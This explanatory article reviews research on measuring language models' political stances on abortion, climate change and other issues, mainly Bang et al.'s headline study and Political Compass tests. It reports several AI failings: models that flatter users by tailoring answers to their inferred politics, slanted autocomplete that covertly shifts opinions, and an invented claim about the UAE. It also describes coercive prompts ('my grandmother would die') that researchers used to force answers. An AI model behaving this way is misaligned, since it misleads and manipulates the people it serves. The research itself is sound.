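# Testing the political stance of language models on contested issues such as abortion and climate change

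## What it means to test a language model's stance on a political issue

A political stance test measures which side, if any, a language model's text supports on a disputed policy question, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether a country should tax carbon emissions. A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. Academics, journalists, AI companies and governments have all run political stance tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) summarise the academic tests in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* and report that leading models usually come out left of centre, closer to liberal Americans than to the public at large. How much such a result means depends on choices the tester made beforehand.

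### Where a lean can enter a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and any stage can add a political lean. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of web pages and other documents. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then tune it on example conversations and on human ratings of answers. They often use the ratings to train a second program, called a reward model, that scores answers automatically. Whoever runs the finished chatbot then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

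Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the public training data of three models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They sampled about 1.4 million documents and used two other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning by 1.7 to 2.6 times. In OLMo's tuning data the ratio was higher, at 6.3 to one in one stage and 4.5 to one in another. The documents' stances on eight policy areas, such as migration and environmental protection, also correlated strongly with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average. However, this correlation rests on only eight areas, and it doesn't show that changing the text would change the model.

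Human ratings can also give a model a political lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that publicly available reward models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined the overall effect of tuning by giving questions from a large US voter survey to the base and tuned versions of three models. The base models mostly scored near the political centre, while all three tuned versions scored close to the average strong Democrat.

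Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it, whereas Ceron and colleagues hold that the pattern is already present by the end of pre-training. Much of this disagreement may be about how strong the lean is. A correlation measures how a model's stances vary from issue to issue, not how strongly the model leans overall, and the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested leaned only weakly. A weak pattern learned from the pre-training text and then amplified by tuning would produce both results. However, the two teams used different questions and mostly different models, so this explanation is only plausible.

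The evidence on system prompts is cleaner, because a tester can change the prompt and keep the questions the same. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a 2025 test in which the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, using system prompts from different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. xAI's business version, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. Users had also noticed a change. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

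### Stance, framing, refusal, error and belief

A stance is the position a text takes on an issue, whether for, against or between the sides. The issues covered here are contested policy questions, on which large parts of the public, or political parties, disagree. Testers often word an issue as a proposition, a claim about what should happen that people can support or oppose, such as "The government should tax carbon emissions."

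One essay in favour of a tax is weak evidence of a model's stance, because its next essay may take a different position. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a consistent tendency across many responses, which they call an issue bias. If the tendency appears even when the request does not ask for a position, it is the model's default stance. Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because people tend to take it to mean a fault that should be corrected. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid it because it assumes a well-defined neutral point, which they think politics lacks.

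Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to mention and in what words, and it can favour a side without stating a position. Each side of the abortion dispute has its own name for it, "reproductive rights" or "the right to life", so a text that adopts either name favours a side even if it makes no argument. Factually accurate text can also favour a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short, accurate accounts of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some accounts came from Wikipedia and others from OpenAI's GPT-4o. People who read GPT-4o's default version then gave slightly more liberal answers to related questions than those who read Wikipedia's, averaging 3.57 against 3.47 on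 a five-point scale. A test that checks only for stated positions could miss this kind of slant.

Refusals need their own label because a model that declines to write about abortion gives the user no arguments, while a balanced essay gives arguments from both sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user reveals a political identity in small talk, asks about abortion or climate change, and then presses twice for a direct answer. The experiment measures whether the chatbot engages separately from which side it takes.

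Factual accuracy is also separate from political stance. An essay on a country's carbon tax can support the tax, oppose it or take no side, whether or not it gets the dates right. Training a model for accuracy doesn't reliably remove a political lean either. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, reward models that the researchers trained on truthfulness data still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

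A stance test measures the positions a model expresses and does not need to assume that the model believes them. Aldahoul and colleagues compare their method to the way political scientists place legislators by their votes. The positions a model expresses can be much less stable from one conversation to the next than a person's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only an opening sentence about who was asking. On 500 questions that sharply divide the US parties, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

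Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user. When they had the models guess which answer an asker of unstated identity wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option three times in four, so an anonymous tester may be getting the answers meant for a liberal one. The small size of the leftward shift is weak evidence by itself, because a share that starts near 75% has little room to rise. The fall to 14–43% is much harder to explain if the models have a fixed political position.

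### The four decisions in every test

Anyone who builds a test has to decide which issues to include, what request to send, how to label the response and what to compare the labels with. An invented request, "Write a short essay on a carbon tax", can illustrate these decisions.

A tester must choose which issue to ask about and what to call it. A carbon tax is only one of many policies that bear on climate change, and a model might treat fuel prices or nuclear power quite differently. The name also matters, because a model can write one essay about "a tax on polluters" and a different one about "a tax on driving". Testers take their issues from opinion surveys, party politics or what users type. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match a user's answers on policy propositions with parties' positions.

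A tester can ask a model for an open-ended response, such as an essay, but must then infer its stance from the text. A forced-choice question, such as "Should the government tax carbon emissions? Answer yes or no", is easy to score but unlike most of what people ask chatbots. A directional prompt, such as "Write an essay in favour of a carbon tax", tells the model which side to argue. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that tests built on directional writing prompts mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. It also found that responses to requests for information or an opinion were far less polarised, though they still tended to drift towards the user's view.

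Small changes in wording can also change the result, a problem known as prompt sensitivity. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted models' scores on the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire. Researchers usually deal with this by repeating the test. Ceron and colleagues, for example, combined six wordings of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and collected 30 answers to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

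Suppose the model writes four paragraphs on how the tax cuts emissions and raises revenue, then one sentence on what it costs poor households. A stance classifier, which is a person or another model, must then label the response. Röttger and colleagues use a five-point scale from "only pro" through "neutral/ambivalent" to "only con", with a separate label for refusal. On that scale the essay is "mostly pro". It hedges, meaning that it favours one side while briefly mentioning the other. A cruder scheme that counted any essay mentioning both sides as balanced would record no lean.

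Suppose the tester sends the request 100 times, and 64 essays favour the tax, 30 are neutral and 6 oppose it. Whether this result shows a lean depends on the neutral baseline, the reference point from which the test measures. If neutral means equal coverage of both sides, the model leans clearly towards the tax. If neutral means matching the average voter, and 65% of voters want the tax, the model appears close to neutral. A tester might instead measure partisan alignment, which is how close the model's stances are to those of a party or its voters. If 80% of one party's voters and 30% of the other's favour the tax, the model's 64% is closer to the first party.

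Where a model appears to stand politically depends a lot on whom it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues had around 40 models vote on bills from the US Congress and answer a voter survey. Most of the models looked moderate on the main partisan dimension when compared with members of Congress, but all of them fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters. The choice of baseline accounts for only part of this gap, because the two comparisons also used different material, and the text of a bill seldom makes clear which vote is the conservative one.

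### Why testers go issue by issue

Many tests combine a model's answers into a single left–right score. If a liberal answer counts as −1 and a conservative one as +1, a model that averages −0.8 on climate and +0.8 on policing scores 0 overall, and so does a model that gives an even mix of answers on both issues. Users who ask about policing would get very different text from the two models.

Aldahoul and colleagues found models whose liberal positions on some issues offset conservative positions on others. Mistral Large expressed liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but a strongly conservative one on policing. They also asked Grok 1,019 political questions that people had previously asked ChatGPT, and had three other models judge the answers. On the 883 questions for which all three gave a valid judgment, Grok's answers were liberal 20% of the time and conservative 13%,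 a net liberal lean of 7 percentage points. The original ChatGPT answers had almost the same net lean, 6 points, but 81% of them were neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's.

This kind of offsetting is less common than the example of Mistral Large suggests. Aldahoul and colleagues measured it by coding each model's answers to 46 survey questions as +1 or −1 and taking their variance. The variance equals 1 − m², where m is the average answer, so it is 1 for a model split evenly between the sides and 0 for one that always picks the same side. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to roughly four in five answers on one side. Strong partisans among the voters averaged 0.61, and the median voter scored 0.79. Most models therefore give fairly consistently liberal answers to survey questions, while a model's liberal and conservative positions offset each other more in its votes on bills and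 court cases.

A single score can also hide shifts in opposite directions on different issues. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that, by July 2025, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

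### Whether slanted text moves people

The tests matter mainly because people use chatbots to learn about politics. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, asks for clarity about chatbot companies' "current value systems" so that users know what they are using.

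In a paper published in Science Advances in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether slanted AI text changes people's minds. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others used an editor in which GPT-3.5, instructed to favour testing, kept suggesting continuations of about 24 words that they could accept with the tab key. Another group read the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted towards the AI's position. The plain list had a weaker effect than the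 suggestions.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those with AI help again moved towards the model's slant, this time GPT-4's, while the control group's did not change. Few people noticed the slant, and roughly three-quarters of those with AI help found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the slant beforehand and explained it to others afterwards, but "nothing helped", co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

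Half a point is a lot for one short essay, but the researchers deliberately slanted the AI and measured only the short-term effect. Participants were also writing their own arguments, which may be more persuasive than reading someone else's.

A model's default lean seems to affect people's views much less. Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans, using three-minute chats about policy proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. They picked models that leaned one way on the topic. Without instructions to argue a side, these models had no detectable effect on people's views (an estimated −0.2 percentage points). Instructing them to argue a side made the effect more than 10 points larger. Shu and colleagues also found a small difference, 0.1 points, for GPT-4o's default summaries, though people read just two short texts. Neither experiment followed people who asked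 the same chatbot political questions for months.

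## News headlines on abortion, climate change and eight other issues

Many early tests gave a model a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test and reported where it fell between left and right. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) thought this hid too much. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, they had models write news headlines about ten policy issues and estimated a separate stance on each. They also looked at what the headlines emphasised and how positive or negative their wording was.

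All eleven models date from 2023, so the results are now historical. Anyone could download the models, which their developers had tuned to chat or follow instructions. They were Solar, Mistral, the Arabic–English model Jais, and two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi and Falcon. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, so Llama 2 13B has about 13 billion.

### The issues and the task

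The ten issues were reproductive rights, immigration, gun control, same-sex marriage, the death penalty, climate change, drug price regulation, public education, healthcare reform and social media regulation. The researchers added four political events: Black Lives Matter, the Hong Kong protests, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the dispute between South Korea and Japan over the Liancourt Rocks. They analysed only the framing of these events because people can take many positions on them, and they did not want to impose their own choice of sides.

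Bang and colleagues drew up the list from earlier research and the topics used by the Pew Research Center (a US polling organisation) and AllSides, a US website that compares news coverage from the left, centre and right. For one of the earlier studies, *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had students label thousands of US newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. With sources like these, most of the issues are ones that divide Americans. AllSides calls its topic page *Abortion*, the neutral name, but Bang and colleagues asked for headlines about "Reproductive Rights", which is one side's name for the issue and can also cover contraception.

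Bang and colleagues chose headlines because *NeuS* (2022), an earlier paper by three of the four researchers, found that the titles of news articles are a good indicator of framing. Newsrooms also use language models to write or suggest headlines, as *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) notes. Journalists normally have an article that needs a headline, but the team gave the models only a topic, using the prompt "Write 10 news headlines about the topic of", so the models had to supply the news as well. They collected 1,000 headlines per topic from each model, or 154,000 in total. The researchers caution that their findings apply only to headlines and that a model's lean may be stronger or weaker in other kinds of writing.

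### From headlines to a stance score

The researchers had no ready-made tool that could read a stance from a headline, so they compared each headline with examples from both sides. The same model wrote the examples, in response to directional prompts such as "Write 10 Pro same-sex marriage news headlines". One of the resulting "pro" headlines was "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry", and one of the "anti" headlines was "Same-Sex Marriage Threatens Traditional Family Values". The paper calls these sets of examples reference anchors. For six of the ten issues, including reproductive rights, the prompts simply put "pro" or "anti" before the name of the issue. The other four had labels of their own:

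| Issue | "Proponent" label | "Opponent" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Climate change advocate | Climate change denier |
| Gun control | Anti-gun | Pro-gun |
| Death penalty | Death penalty proponent | Death penalty opponent |
| Drug price regulation | Supporter | Opponent |

A program called SentenceBERT then converted every headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the headline's meaning. If we picture two embeddings as arrows, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

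For each headline that the model wrote without being told a side, the researchers found the most similar "pro" example and the most similar "anti" example. They averaged the similarities over all n headlines:

d(pro) = −(1/n) × Σ sim(yₖ, pₖ)

Here yₖ is the k-th headline and pₖ is the "pro" example nearest to it. The minus sign turns similarity into a kind of distance, so a lower value means that the headlines are closer to the "pro" side. The same calculation with the "anti" examples gives d(opp). The model's stance is whichever side is closer, and the strength of the stance is the gap between the two distances:

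strength = |d(pro) − d(opp)|

Suppose a model writes just three headlines about abortion, with these invented similarities:

| Headline | Nearest "pro" example | Nearest "anti" example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Then d(pro) is −0.72 and d(opp) is −0.66. On average, the headlines are closer to the "pro" side, with a strength of 0.06, even though the second headline is closer to the "anti" side. The paper prints such scores as percentages, so this one would appear as 6%. That percentage is the gap in average similarity, not the share of headlines that take a side.

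The researchers labelled a model neutral on an issue unless the gap was statistically significant at the 0.01 level, meaning that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a model with no lean. The neutral label therefore depends on the number of headlines, and the same model could be labelled "neutral" in a small test and "pro" in a large one. If the gap varies from headline to headline with a standard deviation of 0.1, a standard test on 1,000 independent headlines can detect an average gap of about 0.008. With 100 headlines, the gap would have to be about 0.026.

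### Which sides the models came out on

Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue (11%) were neutral, and four of those were from Yi-6B. The number is low partly because any detectable gap counts as a stance. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Left, Right, or Center?*, where they had nine newer models summarise news articles and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries left, centre or right. The labels clustered in the centre, and Grok 4 most readily produced a left or right slant on request.

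On abortion, Bang and colleagues found that five models favored reproductive rights, five opposed them and one was neutral. The average strength of these stances was only 3.07, whereas even Yi-6B, the model with the weakest stances overall, averaged 4.77 across the ten issues. The paper's introduction nevertheless gives reproductive rights as an example of an issue on which models are "more liberal". That description does not fit the eleven models as a group, though it does fit Llama-2 13B, which favored reproductive rights with a score of 7.4 and opposed immigration with a score of 14.

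On climate change, Llama-2 13B and Solar strongly favored the "advocate" side, and Mistral moderately favored it. All three showed the same pattern on same-sex marriage. The researchers conclude that the models lean liberal overall, citing results on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, but not abortion or climate change. The models differed most on abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

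Falcon-40B shows why the researchers wanted separate scores. Its headlines were closer to the conservative side on abortion and immigration but leaned towards supporting same-sex marriage, with a score of 19, one of the larger gaps in the study.

Models from the same family sometimes differed in their stances. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 got different stance labels on three of the ten issues. Both favored same-sex marriage, but the larger one scored 23 and the smaller one 3.3. Larger models were not more neutral. Yi-6B had weaker stances than Yi-34B, and Falcon-7B was negligibly less biased than Falcon-40B. These results cover only a few pairs of models, so they don't show how often models from the same family differ.

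### Emphasis and wording

Two sets of headlines can support the same side and still give readers different impressions. Bang and colleagues therefore split framing into content (what a headline mentions) and style (how it is worded). They compared the models with one another and did not try to define a perfectly balanced headline.

To study content, Bang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort headlines into the 15 general frames that Card and colleagues had used for newspaper articles, such as economics, morality, and health and safety. On same-sex marriage, the four models compared in detail had broadly similar mixes of frames and differed most in how often they used "fairness and equality". Small differences here deserve some caution, because Card and colleagues' trained coders agreed with one another less on same-sex marriage than on immigration or smoking.

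Another program picked out the people, places and organisations in the headlines. Llama-2 7B mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model when writing about same-sex marriage, while Yi-34B mentioned it far less than average. The headlines were often about the United States, though no prompt named it. On immigration, Donald Trump was among the ten most-mentioned names for all but two of the models. Jais often wrote about the United Arab Emirates instead. Its sample headlines on same-sex marriage include "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so", which is false. The researchers say their measure does not account for such invented facts.

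To assess style, the researchers used a program that judges whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral towards a target. The stances of Jais, Llama-2 13B and Yi-34B all favoured same-sex marriage, and the tone of their headlines matched. Headlines from Jais and Yi-34B, for instance, were negative about the "Same Sex Marriage Ban".

A separate program, trained on sentences that experts had marked as biased, checked the headlines for slanted wording. For most models it flagged the largest share of headlines on climate change, followed by the death penalty. It flagged the fewest on same-sex marriage, the issue on which Llama-2 13B had its score of 23. Both can be true because a headline such as "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" contains no loaded words but is much closer to the "pro" examples than to the "anti" ones.

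### Whether similarity measures stance

That headline also points to a problem with the stance scores, because it reports a fact and an opponent of same-sex marriage could have written it. The "pro" examples printed in the paper describe couples gaining the right to marry, while the "anti" examples argue that same-sex marriage does harm. A report that a country has legalised same-sex marriage will therefore tend to count as support. Bang and colleagues link the gap between the two Llama models to such reports, since 32% of the larger model's headlines on the issue referred to legalisation, compared with 15% of the smaller model's. The gap could mean that the larger model favours same-sex marriage more, or only that it writes about court rulings more often.

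On abortion, the events in the news could move the score in either direction. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many states then banned or restricted it. An invented headline such as "State Senate Passes Six-Week Abortion Ban" may resemble an abortion opponent's announcement of a victory or an abortion-rights supporter's warning. A real headline on the AllSides page, "Some Republicans Split Over Revived 1864 Arizona Abortion Law", has no obvious side. Because the average strength was just 3.07, the even split between the models could come from differences in which events they wrote about.

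Embeddings make this problem worse, because they capture the topic of a sentence much better than its stance. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) tested a widely used model of the same type as SentenceBERT on pairs of arguments from a debating website. The similarity scores of agreeing and opposing pairs had almost the same distribution, with a divergence of 0.004, where 0 means identical. The researchers also searched tweets by members of the US Congress for matches to "Abortion is healthcare". Four of the five top matches they print reject the claim, including one that reads "abortion is NOT healthcare".

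Newer embedding models still have this weakness. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three of them on finding arguments for or against a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments that the best model returned were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on examples of opposing arguments cut this share to 2%, so embedding models can be trained to separate stances, but they don't do it reliably by default.

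The headline scores still have some value. Both sets of examples are about the same topic, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of the similarity due to topic. Averaging over 1,000 headlines can also bring out a weak signal. But the subtraction preserves any consistent difference between the two sets, not only stance. Bang and colleagues do not report a comparison with human judgments, which would have shown how much of the score reflects stance.

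### Whether scores are comparable between models

Each model was measured against examples it wrote itself, so two models can get opposite labels for the same text. Suppose two models write identical headlines about abortion when given no side, and the headlines have an average similarity of 0.72 to each model's "pro" examples. The first model writes harsh "anti" examples, so the similarity on that side is 0.66 and the model is labelled "pro" with a score of 6. The second writes milder ones, so the similarity is 0.74 and it is labelled "anti" with a score of 2.

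Developers train many chatbots to avoid offensive content, so differences of this kind are plausible. The calculation assumes that a model's two sets of examples are equally extreme, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. They used each model's own examples because models differ in the information they have about an issue, and a shared set might miss the arguments and events that a particular model tends to write about. This is reasonable for studying one model, but a shared set would be easier to defend for ranking models by the strength of their stances.

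### Positions that the two poles leave out

The researchers also acknowledge that two opposing sides cannot represent every view. Someone who supports legal abortion up to 15 weeks, for example, fits neither side well. The average can also hide variety, since a model that writes 500 strongly "pro" headlines and 500 equally strong "anti" ones scores near zero, as does one that writes 1,000 bland headlines.

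The poles for climate change raise a more basic question, because it is unclear what being "for" climate change means. The prompts were for headlines by a "climate change advocate" and a "climate change denier", and a chart in the paper labels the first group "believers". "Denier" concerns whether climate change is real, while "advocate" also suggests support for action. An accurate report of record temperatures is likely to be closer to the "advocate" examples, even if it mentions no policy. A strong score may therefore show only that a model's headlines treat climate change as real. It doesn't show whether the model favours a carbon tax, nuclear power or a ban on new oil wells, which people who accept the science still argue about.

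## Opinion-survey questions put to models

Bang and colleagues had to infer models' stances from how closely headlines resembled one another. Many earlier testers avoided this inference by giving models a questionnaire written for people. When a model picks "disagree" from a list of answers, testers can read its position directly, without a classifier.

Good polling organisations also test their questions on people first, which helps them catch wording that confuses respondents or steers them towards an answer. They publish the survey results, so a tester can put the same question to a model and compare the answers. For example, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) quotes a Pew question on whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters,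 has a different abortion question, whose strictest option is that the law should never permit abortion. Among the 2020 survey respondents analysed in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), just under 10% chose that option.

One of the most popular questionnaires for testing models offers little of either advantage.

### The Political Compass test

The Political Compass test is an online questionnaire from 2001 with 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Each axis runs from −10 to 10.

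The economic score depends on 18 propositions and the social score on 43, according to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Each economic answer therefore carries more weight. Chatterjee found that switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

Only one proposition is about abortion: "Abortion, when the woman's life is not threatened, should always be illegal." At the average weight, completely reversing its answer would move a model about half a point on a 20-point scale, so you can tell almost nothing about its stance on abortion from its place on the compass. The word "always" also means that people who would ban abortion after 15 weeks have to disagree with the proposition, just like people who would allow abortion throughout pregnancy.

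Only one proposition mentions climate science, and it is about heeding climate scientists' warnings that economic growth makes global warming harder to curb. People who accept the science but think the economy can grow while emissions fall have no answer that expresses their view well.

### Answers without the forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten forced the model to choose one of the test's answers. Most placed GPT-3.5 on the libertarian left, but the results varied a lot. The economic and social scores for one version, text-davinci-003, were about (−5, −5) in one study, (0, −4) in another and (2, 3) in a third, which had translated the test into Bangla.

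The team then tested ten models from 2023, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. The prompt listed the four answers but didn't tell the model to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so for only one of the 62 propositions. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave a usable answer to only 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the unusable responses, and 95 stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion. Even so, 63 argued for both sides of the issue and 22 for one side, and only six were refusals.

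Adding "You have to pick one of the four options" produced many more usable answers from some models. Other prompts added "or I will lose my job" or, in the most extreme version, that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never picked an option, even with these prompts. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned such consequences.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, its choice is poor evidence of its political values. There is a case for forcing a choice, because a model that calls itself neutral can still slant what it writes. But a forced answer can reveal that slant only if the model favors the same side in its ordinary writing.

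To check this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each proposition in ten settings, such as a blog post, a newspaper commentary or a podcast. GPT-4 labelled the stance of each text, and its labels matched the researchers' own at least 99% of the time in a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

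The free text was generally further right on economic issues and more libertarian on social ones. However, all of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement, so the models may just disagree more when they write at length. Disagreement counts as a move to the right on left-wing propositions and towards the libertarian side on authoritarian ones. Either way, forced answers were a poor guide to the free text on about a third of the propositions. The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so they don't show what the models would have written by default.

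The wording of the prompt also had a large effect within the multiple-choice format. Asking Mistral for its "perspective" on the propositions placed it at (−3.6, −5.2), while asking how it "perceives" them placed it at (−6.0, −3.5). GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) with a similar change. Each shift is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under one wording and disagreed with them under another. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings, so wording affected the size of the lean much more than its direction.

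### Later uses of the test

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the Political Compass test, usually with more precautions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents each proposition with "strongly agree" first and again with "strongly disagree" first, then averages the results. The researchers also read the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter instead of having it write a reply. This makes threats unnecessary, but the choice is still forced because the method ignores any caveat or refusal the model would have written.

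Chatterjee measures how much of the variation in a score comes from the prompt:

Var[C] = E_s(Var[C | s]) + Var_s(E[C | s])

Here C is the model's score on one axis and s is the version of the prompt. The first term is the average variance among repeated answers to the same version. The second term is the variance between the average scores for different versions, which measures prompt sensitivity.

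Suppose a model scores −4 or −2 equally often with one wording, and 0 or 2 equally often with another. The variance within each wording is 1. The two averages are −3 and 1, which have a variance of 4, so the wording accounts for four-fifths of the total variance of 5. A tester who repeated only the first wording, even hundreds of times, would miss the effect of wording and might report a fairly stable score of −3.

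*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses the official versions of the test in several languages, but its main design cannot show whether a difference in scores between versions comes from the model or from the translation.

Another worry is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement appears in the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple-choice and free-text answers partly for this reason. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 Political Compass propositions where agreeing is the right-wing answer, 20 where it is the left-wing answer, and six that are ambiguous or not political. A model that agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, on a scale where positive numbers are right-wing. All six of their models scored strongly left, so acquiescence cannot explain that result.

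### Questions from US election surveys and Pew

*Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models with questions from ANES and Pew. Of these models, 19 came from the United States, 19 from China and the Middle East, and five from Europe. A preprint appeared in 2024, and a journal published a revised version in 2026.

The study separates partisan orientation, meaning which US party a model's answers favour, from what the researchers call sociopolitical engagement. The revised preprint divides nine topics between them:

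| Dimension | Topics | What the score records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan orientation | Presidential race, immigration, abortion, which party handles issues better | Pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral answers |
| Sociopolitical engagement | Foreign policy, discrimination against Jews and Muslims, climate change, misinformation, the importance of national problems | Concern, support or accuracy |

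The team developed an "entropy-weighted bias score" to measure partisan orientation. Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. It is zero when all the answers fall on the same side and highest when they split evenly. Weighting by entropy makes the score reflect how consistently a model leans as well as which way it leans.

The preprint has four questions on abortion. One is the Pew question with four levels of legality, and the other three ask how well a statement, such as "the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman", describes the respondent's views. "Somewhat well" counts as neutral in these three, but the Pew question has no neutral answer. "Legal in all cases" and "legal in most cases" both count as pro-Democrat, so the score is the same whether a model's answer rules out every restriction or allows some.

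Most models gave centre-left or left-leaning answers. The 2024 version of the preprint reports left-leaning answers on the highly polarised topics and more moderate ones on the rest. Positive scores on the presidential race favour the Democrat. Models released up to March 2024 scored above 0.5, and later models scored an estimated 0.2 or so. Larger models also favoured the Democrats' handling of issues more strongly. Not all of these trends were statistically significant, and the revised preprint reports no consistent relationship between a model's lean and its size or release date. The journal version also concludes that size is not a strong predictor.

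For the second dimension, the team sorted models by their pattern of answers. Eleven stood out for their concern about misinformation, nine were "balanced progressive", nine showed low engagement with global issues, and five were "social justice oriented". The remaining nine have no group in the preprint's table. These labels are hard to interpret because "engagement" combines attitudes, such as worry about global warming, with factual knowledge, such as who won the 2020 election.

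The two climate questions have further problems. Neither is about climate policy. One asks how sure the respondent is that global warming is *not* happening, and the other asks how worried the respondent is about it. In the preprint's appendix, "extremely sure" and "very worried" both receive the top score of 4. Unless the researchers reversed one scale before combining them, a model whose answers denied global warming could get a similar total to one whose answers expressed great worry about it.

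The preprint's abstract gave climate change and foreign policy as examples of less polarised issues, but the journal abstract gives only foreign policy. The preprint also included a question about which party would handle climate change better, and grouped it with the highly polarised topics. Even in the preprint, then, whether climate change counted as highly polarised depended on the question.

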